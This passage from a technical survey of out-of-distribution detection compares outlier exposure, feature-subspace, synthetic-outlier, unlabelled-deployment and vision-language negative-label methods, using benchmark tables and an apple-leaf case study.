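The weight w(x) falls as the ratio q(x)/p(x) rises. Ranking inputs by w(x) alone would give the best possible detector for outliers with density q. But the score also depends on max_c P(c|x), the probability of the most likely class, which can change the ranking.

Outlier exposure reduces the confusion between label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty but does not remove it. In an example with ten classes and λ = 0.5, image A clearly shows one training class but lies where training outliers are four times as dense as ID images, so w = 1/3 and its softmax score is 40%. Image B shows two training classes, each equally likely to be its label, and lies where the two densities are equal, so w = 2/3 and its score is 36.7%. A is more likely to be an outlier based on the density ratio, but B has the lower softmax score and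 is therefore ranked as more likely to be OOD.

The formula also contains only the density of the outliers used in training. An input from a new kind of outlier gets a high w(x) if it falls where ID images are common and training outliers are rare. Where neither occurs, the loss does not constrain the network, and the network's output depends on how it extrapolates. Training on the wrong outliers can therefore make detection worse. In the Gaussian example, the detector looked for outliers on the wrong side and missed nearly all of them.

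### The 2018 results

Detecting the test outliers would be trivial if the network had trained on them, so Hendrycks and colleagues required the training and test outliers to be disjoint. For the small-image datasets, they took training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of pictures from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR. For larger images, they used ImageNet-22K without the images of ImageNet-1K. They chose λ on separate validation outliers.

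The table compares maximum softmax probability before and after fine-tuning the classifier with outlier exposure. The figures are averages over all the test outliers for each in-distribution dataset.

| ID dataset | Reverse FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% → 0.1% | 98.0% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% → 9.5% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% → 38.5% | 73.1% → 87.9% |
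| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% → 14.0% | 64.9% → 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 63.5% → 28.2% | 66.5% → 90.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the original classifier had to flag 34.9% of in-distribution images to catch 95% of the outliers, while the classifier trained with outlier exposure had to flag only 9.5%. The networks with outlier exposure also trained for a few more epochs, but that is unlikely to explain gains of this size.

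Some of the test outliers were artificial and easy to learn, including random noise and coloured blobs for CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure reduced reverse FPR95 from 47.6% to 0.5% on one kind of noise. The reduction on Textures, from 42.8% to 12.2%, is more informative about performance on real images.

Outlier exposure also helped a density model. PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, gave house-number images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, so its AUROC on them was 15.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned it with a loss that penalises the model unless an outlier's log-likelihood is lower than an ID image's by a fixed margin, which raised the AUROC to 75.8%. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100 images, from 52.4% to 68.5%.

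The disjointness rule keeps test images out of the training set, but the training set can still contain other pictures of the same kinds of thing. A network may therefore do well on test scenes because it trained on similar ones.

### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, tested how much the gains depend on the choice of outliers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without outliers, with 300,000 random images as outliers, and with YFCC15M, a collection of about 15 million photographs from Flickr.

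The comparison uses two kinds of test. The first takes its outliers from six other datasets, including images of house numbers, textures and scenes. The second trains the network on some classes and uses others as outliers, for example six CIFAR-10 classes for training and the remaining four as outliers. The table gives the average AUROC of maximum softmax probability and the classification accuracy of the network trained on all of CIFAR-10.

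| Training | Other datasets | New classes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| Exposure to 300,000 random images | 98.6% | 93.2% | 94.2% |
| Exposure to YFCC15M | 97.5% | 87.5% | 95.5% |

Both outlier sets helped when the test outliers came from other datasets. When the test outliers were new classes, the random images raised the average, but exposure to YFCC15M lowered it slightly compared with ordinary training. The random images did not help on every split. With some Tiny ImageNet classes as ID data and others as outliers, they lowered AUROC from 79.8% to 78.7%.

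Wang and colleagues then used larger images and a ResNet-50, with either YFCC15M or the Places scene photographs as training outliers. The test outliers were again new classes, split into an easy and a hard group for each ID dataset. The table gives the AUROC of the maximum logit, with the easy group first.

| Training | ImageNet | Birds | Cars | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.3% / 75.1% | 88.3% / 79.3% | 94.0% / 82.2% | 90.7% / 82.6% |
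| Exposure to Places | 82.4% / 75.6% | 79.2% / 73.8% | 91.0% / 78.7% | 88.4% / 79.2% |
| Exposure to YFCC15M | 79.4% / 72.6% | 75.2% / 70.3% | 84.0% / 71.3% | 74.2% / 66.6% |

Exposure to Places raised AUROC by two points on the easy ImageNet classes and by half a point on the hard ones. In every other comparison in the table, exposure lowered AUROC, by as much as 16 points for aircraft. The bird results make sense if the classifier has to detect an unfamiliar beak or wing pattern, since scenes and holiday photographs don't train it to do that.

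The two gains on ImageNet are also uncertain. Both groups of outliers come from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which many images contain ImageNet objects. A network that learned to flag some of those objects would appear to improve.

The effect of exposure also depends on the detection score. The exposure loss acts directly on maximum softmax probability, yet this score did worse than the maximum logit after exposure to YFCC15M. On the easy ImageNet classes, its AUROC fell from 80.2% to 68.4%, while the maximum logit's AUROC fell by only a point.

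### Overlap between training and test outliers

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that exposure works when the auxiliary outliers resemble the test outliers, and that such a set is much harder to find for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10. They checked this in three ways:

- They plotted the highest activation in the network's last feature layer for ID images, test outliers and auxiliary outliers. On CIFAR-10, the activations of the 300,000 random images closely matched those of the test outliers. On the larger datasets, the match was weaker.
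- For each test outlier, they searched the ID and auxiliary training images for its nearest neighbours in feature space. The neighbours were auxiliary images in the small-image tests, but not consistently so in the large ones.
- They measured the distance between each test set and each auxiliary set. For every test outlier they averaged the distances from its normalised feature vector to its nearest auxiliary vectors, then averaged over the test set. They also used a second measure, which compares the two distributions as a whole. By both measures, AUROC fell as the distance grew.

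A correlation between distance and AUROC could arise for other reasons, since a test set far from the auxiliary images may also be hard for every detector. The swap on CIFAR-10 is better evidence because it changed the outliers while the network design, ID data and test sets stayed the same. The average AUROC on new classes fell by 5.7 points.

Overlap between the auxiliary set and the ID data may also be part of the problem. Many Flickr photographs show birds, cars and dogs. Unless someone removes these pictures, the loss trains the network to be uncertain about its own classes, which corresponds to a high q(x) where p(x) is also high. Places poses the same risk for ImageNet, since many of its scenes contain ImageNet objects.

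Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, argued that training and test outliers need not be similar, because their house-number classifier became better at detecting emojis after training on natural images as outliers. The two findings are compatible if the required similarity depends on the task. House numbers occupy a narrow part of the space of images, so a network can learn to treat almost everything else as an outlier. Such a general rule is much less useful when the task is to tell one bird species from another.

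Their experiments also identified some properties of a useful auxiliary set:

- Variety matters more than size. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100 and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which rose from 78.5% to 85.1% and then barely changed, at 85.3%. With 80 Million Tiny Images, using only 50,000 of the pictures made almost no difference.
- A narrow set can be nearly useless. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to CIFAR-10 images hardly improved.
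- Noise teaches little. When the outliers were ID images with random noise added, the network did not learn to detect new kinds of outlier.
- Harder outliers bring a trade-off. Giving more weight to the outliers that the network found difficult improved detection of the hardest test images but slightly worsened detection of noise.

### An added "other" class

A designer can also give the network an extra class for outliers instead of training it to assign them equal probabilities across the existing classes. If the network is trained on the same images, the ideal probability of the extra class depends only on the ratio q(x)/p(x) and the relative number of outliers. Label uncertainty therefore no longer interferes, but the probability still depends on q, the density of the training outliers.

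Li and colleagues tested the idea on a deliberately small problem. They trained a ResNet-18 to recognise two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as examples of the "other" class. They then tested it on the remaining 96 classes and compared the results with the similarity of the class names, measured using the language model BERT.

The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class because they resemble cups. It did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines. As with the cats and dogs in the earlier experiment, nothing in its training distinguished a porcupine from other small animals.

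This comparison used only two classes of outliers, which is close to the worst case for exposure. The results from 2018 suggest that a few dozen classes would do better. But the reject class had no advantage in those experiments either. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, even with exposure, classifiers with a reject class detected outliers less well than ordinary classifiers trained to give all classes equal probability on outliers.

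### The cost in accuracy

In theory, outlier exposure need not reduce accuracy. The formula for f_c(x) adds the same term, [1 − w(x)]/K, to every class, so the most probable class stays the same. But when w(x) is close to zero, all the probabilities are nearly equal, and a small error in the network's estimates can rank the wrong class first.

Outlier exposure usually causes only a small measured drop in accuracy on ordinary test images. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ to keep the drop negligible. In Wang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, exposure to the random images lowered accuracy from 95.5% to 94.2%, which is about 28% more mistakes, while exposure to YFCC15M did not lower it.

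Outlier exposure can lower accuracy much more on familiar classes when the images look different from those in training. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without exposure to TIN-597, an auxiliary set from the OpenOOD benchmark, and ran each version three times. They measured accuracy on images of CIFAR-10 classes from two other datasets, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. Exposure lowered accuracy on these images by more than ten points.

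A likely reason is that the network learned to assign nearly equal probabilities to pictures in the style of the auxiliary images, as well as to pictures of new objects. It then does the same for a ship photographed in that style, although "ship" is a training class. The size of the loss may be specific to this setup, which used one network, one outlier set and exposure throughout training instead of a short fine-tuning at the end.

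In the same experiment, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the six OOD datasets but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the auxiliary photographs.

Wang and colleagues combined classification and detection in a measure they call outlier-aware accuracy. It is the share of images that the system either accepts and labels correctly, or flags when its label would have been wrong. With maximum softmax probability as the score, the average outlier-aware accuracy over all thresholds was 66.1% after ordinary training and 62.3% after outlier exposure with YFCC15M.

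### RecOE and other recent methods

Later methods keep the auxiliary outliers but choose or use them differently. POEM, from 2022, selects outliers near the boundary with the ID data. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduced RecOE, which acts on the features instead of the class probabilities.

RecOE learns two subspaces of the feature space, one that captures most of the variation in ID features and one that does so for the auxiliary outliers. It also trains the network to make each kind of feature fit badly in the other's subspace. The score is

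S(x) = E_out(x) − E_ID(x),

where each E is the squared length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the respective subspace. Suppose, ignoring the centring of the features, that the ID subspace is the horizontal axis and the outlier subspace the vertical axis. A feature vector (0.8, 0.6) then has E_ID = 0.36 and E_out = 0.64, so its score of 0.28 points to an ID input.

Shen and colleagues compared these methods with detectors that use no outliers. The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers came from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-21K for ImageNet.

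| Method | Trained on outliers | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 52.2% | 75.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | No | 19.6% | 49.5% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 13.8% | 61.9% |
| POEM | Yes | 17.8% | 67.8% |
| RecOE | Yes | 4.4% | 36.3% |

Ordinary outlier exposure had a lower miss rate than Mahalanobis++ on CIFAR-10 and a higher one on ImageNet. POEM, which uses outliers near the boundary, did worse than ordinary exposure on both datasets.

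The results on the separate datasets for CIFAR-10 show where the advantage of exposure comes from:

| FPR95 | Textures | Places365 | LSUN, cropped | LSUN, resized | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 15.7% | 45.3% | 1.5% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 21.8% | 44.9% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| RecOE | 11.3% | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Exposure clearly beats Mahalanobis++ only on the last two datasets, which contain scene photographs shrunk to CIFAR's size. The Tiny ImageNet outliers were also shrunk, so the network may have learned to recognise resizing artifacts. On the other three datasets, exposure misses 22.6% on average and Mahalanobis++ misses 20.9%. RecOE's gain is more convincing because it includes a large improvement on Places365.

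The ImageNet comparison is less well controlled. The detectors without outlier exposure used a network with 68.7% accuracy, while fine-tuning brought the exposed networks to 73–76%. Part of the gap between Mahalanobis++ and RecOE could therefore come from the better classifier.

A version of RecOE that leaves the network unchanged and fits only the two subspaces allows a fairer comparison. Its FPR95 is 46.8%, against 49.5% for Mahalanobis++ and 48.6% for the best detector without outliers. That detector measures how well a nonlinear version of principal component analysis reconstructs the features. With the same network, access to real outliers therefore lowered FPR95 by about two points. The further drop to 36.3% required retraining the network, and no comparison isolates how much of that drop depended on the outliers.

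The averages also hide large differences between the ImageNet test sets:

| FPR95 | iNaturalist plants | SUN scenes | Places scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 50.2% | 66.2% | 76.1% | 5.7% |
| RecOE | 7.9% | 30.7% | 51.7% | 55.1% |

RecOE misses far fewer plants but almost ten times as many textures. This fits the overlap explanation, since ImageNet-21K has many plant classes and consists mainly of objects and living things, not patterns.

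If 59.5% of Places images contain an ImageNet object, as in the sample that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked, even a perfect detector would have a measured FPR95 of 56.5%. RecOE's 51.7% is lower, so some of its apparent success probably comes from flagging images that do contain a training class. Shen and colleagues call the two scene datasets near-OOD, but scenes are not closely related to ImageNet's classes. Wang and colleagues' tests on new classes remain better evidence about closely related classes.

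### When exposure lowers the miss rate

Whether outlier exposure helps depends on which outliers a system will receive. On a mixture of plants and textures, RecOE would miss fewer outliers than Mahalanobis++ only if plants made up more than 54% of the mixture. A designer can make the same calculation for other kinds of outlier, but has to know roughly how common each kind will be.

Outlier exposure is most likely to help when the designer can collect varied examples of the expected outliers and remove any that show a training class. The evidence for this is strong for small images and for outliers from clearly different datasets. When the outliers are new classes closely related to the training classes, exposure to a general collection of photographs has helped detection little on ImageNet and clearly worsened it on birds, cars and aircraft.

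After outlier exposure, accuracy on familiar objects in unfamiliar styles can fall by ten points while accuracy on the ordinary test set stays almost the same. The designer of a system that must also classify such images should therefore measure accuracy on them before and after exposure.

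## Partial substitutes for real outlier data

A designer without a suitable set of real outliers can still give the detector more than labelled ID images. The options range from artificial outliers, which contain no information about real ones, to a few real examples of every outlier class.

### Artificial outliers made from ID data

Artificial outliers are examples based on a guess about the OOD density q. VOS (2022) generates them in feature space. It fits a Gaussian to the features of each class, samples points from the low-density edges and trains the network to separate them from ID features by their energy. *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* calls the Gaussian assumption "strong and restrictive" and introduces a successor, NPOS, that drops it.

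Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, makes outliers by damaging the training images. The method, ASCOOD, has three steps:

1. For a training image of class c, compute how much the logit of class c would change with each pixel value (the gradient).
2. Keep only the largest gradient values, typically the top 10%, and add a multiple of them to the image.
3. Train the network to classify the original images and to give all classes equal probability on the damaged copies.

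Suppose an image has one bird pixel and one background pixel, both with value 0.5, and the logit for "bird" is 3 times the first plus 0.2 times the second. The logit is 1.6 and its gradient is (3, 0.2). Adding the first gradient value to the bird pixel changes the image to (3.5, 0.5). This destroys the bird and leaves the background intact, but raises the logit to 10.6. The image is a useful training outlier because the network is confident that it shows a bird when it no longer does. Subtracting the gradient would also destroy the bird, but the logit would fall, so the network would learn little from the image.

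Regmi tested these methods on closely related classes, using 10 of 100 aircraft types and 46 of 196 car models as outliers. Outlier exposure used real photographs of scenes.

| AUROC | Aircraft | Cars |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score, ordinary training | 85.8% | 86.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, ordinary training | 86.8% | 88.3% |
| VOS | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| NPOS | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 82.9% | 85.6% |
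| ASCOOD | 89.8% | 91.9% |

VOS did no better than the energy score on an ordinary network, and NPOS did much worse. ASCOOD beat outlier exposure, probably because a damaged aircraft looks more like an unfamiliar aircraft than a landscape does. Subtracting the gradient instead of adding it lowered ASCOOD's AUROC to 83.6% on aircraft and 86.3% on cars.

ASCOOD also helps when the background misleads the classifier. In the Waterbirds dataset, about 90% of water birds appear over water and about 90% of land birds over land, and the outliers are backgrounds with no bird. ASCOOD reached an AUROC of 97.5%, compared with 77.2% for maximum softmax probability on an ordinary network.

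These results depend on more than the labelled ID images. The networks for aircraft, cars and Waterbirds all started from ImageNet pretraining, although Regmi describes the method as needing no external data. According to the supplement to *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, Regmi also tuned the detection scores on validation outliers and varied the recipe by dataset. The CIFAR-100 recipe shuffled the important pixels and reached an average AUROC of 91.4% on five far-OOD datasets, while adding the gradient reached at most 88.3%. Regmi could not have known which recipe to choose from ID data alone.

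### Outliers between the classes

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, assume that near-OOD inputs have features between those of the training classes. They first train a classifier until the features of each class gather tightly around their mean and all the class means lie at about the same distance r from the overall centre. They then blend the features of two images from different classes, giving them weights λ and 1 − λ. With C classes arranged symmetrically, a blend of two class means lies at a distance of

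r √[1 − 2λ(1 − λ) · C/(C − 1)]

from the centre. For ten classes and equal weights, this is two thirds of r. An auxiliary part of the network learns to place the blends at shorter distances than ID features, and the designer discards it after training. (The published algorithm rescales each blend to length one before this step, which removes much of the difference in length that the formula describes.)

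The table gives each score's near-OOD AUROC on the OpenOOD test sets after this training. The last row is the ordinary baseline from OpenOOD.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the feature vector | 92.4% | 43.1% | 74.8% |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 88.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.2% | 82.3% | 84.2% |
| Maximum softmax probability, ordinary training | 88.0% | 80.3% | 83.3% |

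BootOOD's headline results use the best score for each dataset. With maximum softmax probability on every dataset, it gains only one to two points. Wang, Qin and colleagues write that they chose the score on validation data containing only ID images, but ID images alone are not enough to determine which score detects outliers best. A designer who chose feature length because it worked on CIFAR-10 would get a detector worse than chance on CIFAR-100.

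The assumption that outliers lie between classes can also fail. In Li and colleagues' three-class experiment, the dogs overlapped with the cats, so no blend of cats and trucks would represent them.

Other researchers use image generators to make more realistic outliers. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues argue that existing artificial outliers often lie too far from the ID data, and use a diffusion model to make harder ones (*Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). Li combines a diffusion model with a language model that can interpret images (*Synthesizing Near Boundary OOD Samples for Out of Distribution Detection*, 2025). If such models were trained on outside images, they can add information about real outlier classes that the ID data lack.

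### Pretraining as hidden exposure

A pretrained classifier may have learned the outlier classes before fine-tuning on the ID data. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) took transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The best earlier AUROC on this pair was about 85%. Their best transformer reached 96.2% with the Mahalanobis distance and 92.1% with maximum softmax probability. When they sorted the images by eye, they reached an AUROC of about 96%.

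The transformer was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has labelled classes for dogs, ships, trucks and other subjects of CIFAR-10. It had therefore already learned to distinguish many of the "unseen" classes from those of CIFAR-100, even though its fine-tuning included no CIFAR-10 images.

Two of Fort and colleagues' comparisons help to show how much this matters:

- A transformer pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, while one pretrained with labels reached 93.1% at nearly the same classification accuracy. Labels may therefore account for about four points.
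- A large convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet-21K reached only 90.1%, although it classified CIFAR-100 slightly better than a transformer that reached 95.5%. Seeing the classes in advance is therefore not the whole explanation.

Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, raise the same concern about CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They are somewhat reassured because CLIP's makers found that removing data that overlapped with test tasks hardly changed average performance. But removing matching images leaves other photographs of the same classes in the training set, so the check does not rule out hidden exposure.

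A fairer test uses classes that the pretraining data cannot contain. Fort and colleagues came close to this with bacterial DNA, using sequences from ten classes discovered before 2011 as ID data and from 60 classes discovered after 2016 as test outliers. They pretrained a transformer to fill in missing letters of the sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. With the Mahalanobis distance, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network.

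Pretraining can therefore help with classes the model has never seen, although some of the gain may come from the change of network. The experiment also used outliers. The pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from another 60 classes, discovered between 2011 and 2016, and Fort and colleagues used outliers from those classes to choose the final model.

### A handful of real outliers

Fort and colleagues next added a few labelled images of each outlier class. They kept the pretrained transformer fixed and trained a small classifier on its features, with K outputs for the ID classes and O outputs for the outlier classes. They repeated the outlier images during training so that the far more numerous ID images did not swamp them. The score is the total probability of the ID classes:

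S(x) = Σ_{c ≤ K} p_c(x).

This score can be high even when the model is unsure which ID class is correct. If a photograph of a cup on a desk gets 48% for cup, 48% for desk and 4% for the outlier classes combined, its score is 96%, while its maximum softmax probability is 48%.

The table gives AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

| Images per outlier class | Transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Transformer not fine-tuned |
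|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.2% | not reported |
| 1 | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 97.7% |

Using ten images, one per CIFAR-10 class, removed about two thirds of the remaining error. On the bacterial sequences, adding examples of the test classes raised AUROC from 76.7% to 88.5%.

In both experiments, the training outliers came from the same classes as the test outliers, which Hendrycks and colleagues' rule for outlier exposure forbids. The results therefore show how well a detector can recognise outlier classes the designer already knows about, but not how well it would do on a new, eleventh class.

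Liznerski and colleagues tested small sets of general outliers in anomaly detection, where the task is to separate a single normal class from everything else. On an ImageNet benchmark, an ordinary classifier needed only 256 random outlier images to beat the best earlier methods. With one well-chosen image, it reached an AUROC of 79.3%. The method needed more outliers when the normal data combined many classes, as they do in OOD detection. Random photographs were also not very informative for detecting subtle manufacturing defects.

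### Unlabelled inputs from deployment

A system in use receives real outliers mixed with ID inputs, and its designer can learn from this mixture without labelling it. WOODS, a method from 2022, trains a classifier and detector on labelled ID data and the mixture. It minimises the share of the mixture that the detector accepts, subject to limits on the false-alarm rate (5%, for example) and the classification error, both measured on the labelled data.

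To see why this works, let π be the share of outliers in the mixture, a the false-alarm rate and m the miss rate. The detector flags a share

(1 − π)a + π(1 − m)

of the mixture. If a and π are fixed, the only way to flag more is to miss fewer outliers. Suppose the mixture has 10,000 inputs, of which 1,000 are outliers, and two detectors each flag 5% of ID inputs. Both raise about 450 false alarms. If one flags 950 inputs and the other 1,250, the first has caught about 500 outliers and the second about 800. The designer can prefer the second without knowing π or which inputs are outliers. Because a count changes in jumps, WOODS replaces it with a smooth approximation that training can minimise.

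The procedure assumes that the familiar inputs in the mixture have the same distribution as the labelled ones. If growers start using a new camera, training can teach the detector to reject their photographs of healthy and diseased leaves along with the flowers. Flagging these leaves increases the share of the mixture that the detector flags, and it does not break the limit on false alarms, which is measured on labelled photographs from the old camera.

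Rare outliers also provide little information. At π = 1%, the 10,000 inputs contain only 100 outliers, while the number of false alarms varies by chance by about 22 from sample to sample. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the dilution by clustering the inputs and giving likely outliers more weight than likely ID inputs, updating the weights during training.

### Outlier names and the negative-label score

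Vision-language models such as CLIP let a designer describe outliers in words. These models turn an image and a text into vectors that point in similar directions if the text fits the image. The designer classifies an image by comparing its vector with those of the class names, so the classifier needs no ID training images.

Fort and colleagues found that the names of the outlier classes can replace images of them. With only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images as outliers with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 class names raised it to 94.7%. When the outliers were images of house numbers, adding the word "number" raised AUROC from 93.1% to 99.7%.

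The negative-label score, from a method called NegLabel, generalises this idea. Let a(x, t) = exp(cos(x, t)/0.01), where cos(x, t) is the cosine similarity between the vectors of image x and text t. With ID names t_c and negative names n_m, the score is

S(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / [Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m)].

Suppose "weasel" is the only ID name. The table gives hypothetical similarities and the resulting scores for two photographs.

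| Photograph | "weasel" | "tayra" | "bicycle" | Score with "bicycle" as the negative name | Score with "tayra" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weasel | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.15 | over 99.9% | 95.3% |
| Tayra | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.15 | over 99.9% | 11.9% |

"Bicycle" fits neither animal, so it cannot help separate them. "Tayra" fits the second photograph slightly better than "weasel" does, and the exponential turns this small difference into a large one. "Tayra" also lowers the real weasel's score a little, so a long list of similar names can cause false alarms.

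### Which names help on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared sources of negative names on Fi-ImageNet-1k, their set of images that people had mistaken for ImageNet classes. They used eight vision-language models and four main vocabularies:

- WordNet names: the 5,000 words from the WordNet database least similar to any ID name.
- EOE names: 500 outlier categories invented by a language model. EOE comes from Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and its score also subtracts a penalty based on the best-fitting outlier name.
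- Near-siblings: about 19,600 names from GPT-5.4, which Rozumnyi and colleagues asked for 20 close relatives of each ImageNet class.
- True names: the 522 correct labels of the test outliers, which no designer would have.

The table gives FPR95. The first row uses the best of seven scores that need only the ID names.

| Negative names | Mean of eight models | CLIP-B/16 | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|---|
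| None | 77.8% | 87.0% | 71.8% |
| WordNet | 74.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |
| EOE | 70.2% | 79.7% | 64.6% |
| Near-siblings | 58.6% | 73.4% | 51.3% |
| True names | 13.8% | 33.6% | 6.0% |

WordNet names help little because the selection keeps words that are far from every ImageNet class and so tends to exclude "tayra". The near-siblings include many more names of this kind. They are much less useful for outliers that have nothing to do with ImageNet's classes, as the mean FPR95 on other test sets shows:

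| Test set | WordNet | Near-siblings | Both lists | True names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 44.9% | 50.4% | 40.7% | 5.3% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 66.3% | 55.5% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 40.4% | 5.2% | not available |

Choosing a vocabulary thus also means making an assumption about q. EOE has separate prompts for far, near and fine-grained outliers. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, its FPR95 ranged from 70.2% with the fine-grained prompt to 83.4% with the near-OOD prompt. On Places, however, the fine-grained prompt was the worst of the three. In Cao and colleagues' own near-OOD test, which used small groups of ImageNet classes, EOE lowered FPR95 by only 2.1 points.

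Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are good enough and that the vocabulary limits detection. The 45-point gap between near-siblings and true names supports this conclusion, since the images, models and scoring formula are the same. Most of the missing information is about which outliers to expect, as the oracle experiments on classifier features also suggested. Representation still matters for weaker models, since CLIP-B/16 misses a third of the images even with the true names.

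However, better vocabularies may not close the whole gap. The list of true names contains only the classes in the test, but a list for real use would have to cover every plausible outlier, and each extra name competes with the ID names. When Rozumnyi and colleagues kept an average of 74 siblings per class instead of 20, FPR95 on Fi-ImageNet-1k rose to 60.9%. The result for near-siblings may also be somewhat favourable, because GPT-5.4 generated those names and supplied descriptions to the people who labelled the test images.

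### Which methods still avoid outlier exposure

Methods that use artificial outliers made from ID data can meet the strict definition of detection without outlier exposure, which also rules out using OOD examples to choose settings. ASCOOD, as Regmi tested it, does not meet this definition because its tuning used real outliers. BootOOD would meet it if the designer fixed the score in advance.

Using generated names also counts as working without outlier exposure if the designer chooses the prompt and the length of the list without looking at test outliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues chose the EOE prompt and the number of WordNet names based on results on Fi-ImageNet-1k, so their figures for the two methods are slightly optimistic. Using the outliers' true names is a form of exposure, even without images.

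Few-shot training and WOODS both learn from real outliers and are therefore forms of outlier exposure. WOODS only removes the need to label them.

Pretrained models are the hardest case. A detector can be built on one without deliberate outlier exposure, but its error rate on classes from the pretraining data does not measure how well it detects classes the network has never seen. Measuring that requires outliers absent from the pretraining data, such as species or products that appeared after the data was collected.

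## Tests on data from applications

The standard benchmarks consist mostly of photographs of varied everyday things. A system in an orchard or a hospital receives more uniform images, often from one kind of camera or scanner, and its outliers may be unfamiliar species, diseases or instruments. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that error rates and method rankings from the benchmarks do not reliably carry over to such data.

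### Apple leaves

In the apple-leaf study of May 2026, Shah fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on 8,527 of the 15,675 photographs. The test outliers were 8,041 pictures of cars, 5,640 of textures and 8,189 of flowers. Methods that train on outliers used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O.

Two of the methods are new here:

- Independent outputs replace the softmax with a separate probability for each class, so all five can be low at once. The score is the largest of them. This changes the training but requires no outliers.
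- Energy fine-tuning uses outliers to widen the gap between the energy of leaves and that of other images.

| Method | Outliers in training | Balanced accuracy | FPR95, cars | FPR95, textures | FPR95, flowers | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | No | 93.4% | 100.0% | 94.2% | 100.0% | 41.5% |
| Energy score, same network | No | 93.4% | 99.5% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 40.4% |
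| Independent outputs | No | 94.2% | 90.4% | 66.0% | 74.5% | 79.4% |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 93.6% | 55.1% | 27.6% | 84.7% | 82.6% |
| WOODS | Yes, unlabelled | 91.6% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 84.7% | 76.2% |
| Energy fine-tuning | Yes | 92.3% | 30.6% | 23.1% | 21.2% | 95.2% |
| Added "other" class | Yes | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

These FPR95 figures could be either miss rates or reverse FPR95. Under either reading, a classifier with 93% accuracy on leaves rejected flowers too poorly to be useful.

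On flowers, independent outputs had a lower FPR95 than outlier exposure, even though they used no outliers, but outlier exposure had a higher AUROC. Outlier exposure also did much better on cars and textures. Independent outputs beat WOODS on flowers by both measures, although about half of the WOODS mixture was outliers. Shah expects deployed systems to collect a higher share of outliers, which should improve WOODS's results.

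The ordinary classifier's features already contained much of the information needed to detect flowers as out-of-distribution. When Shah scored images by their distance in feature space to the five nearest training images, AUROC on flowers was 81%, close to the result of outlier exposure.

Shah excludes the added "other" class from the comparison, treating it as an upper bound because it assumes labelled outliers. But outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same 1,600 images, also marked as outliers. The methods differed in training, because the network with the added class started again from the ImageNet weights, while the others started from the finished leaf classifier. That network's result was near-perfect, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues found that a reject class did worse than ordinary outlier exposure. The results may differ because apple leaves are a narrow category, so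 a network can learn to treat anything else as an outlier.

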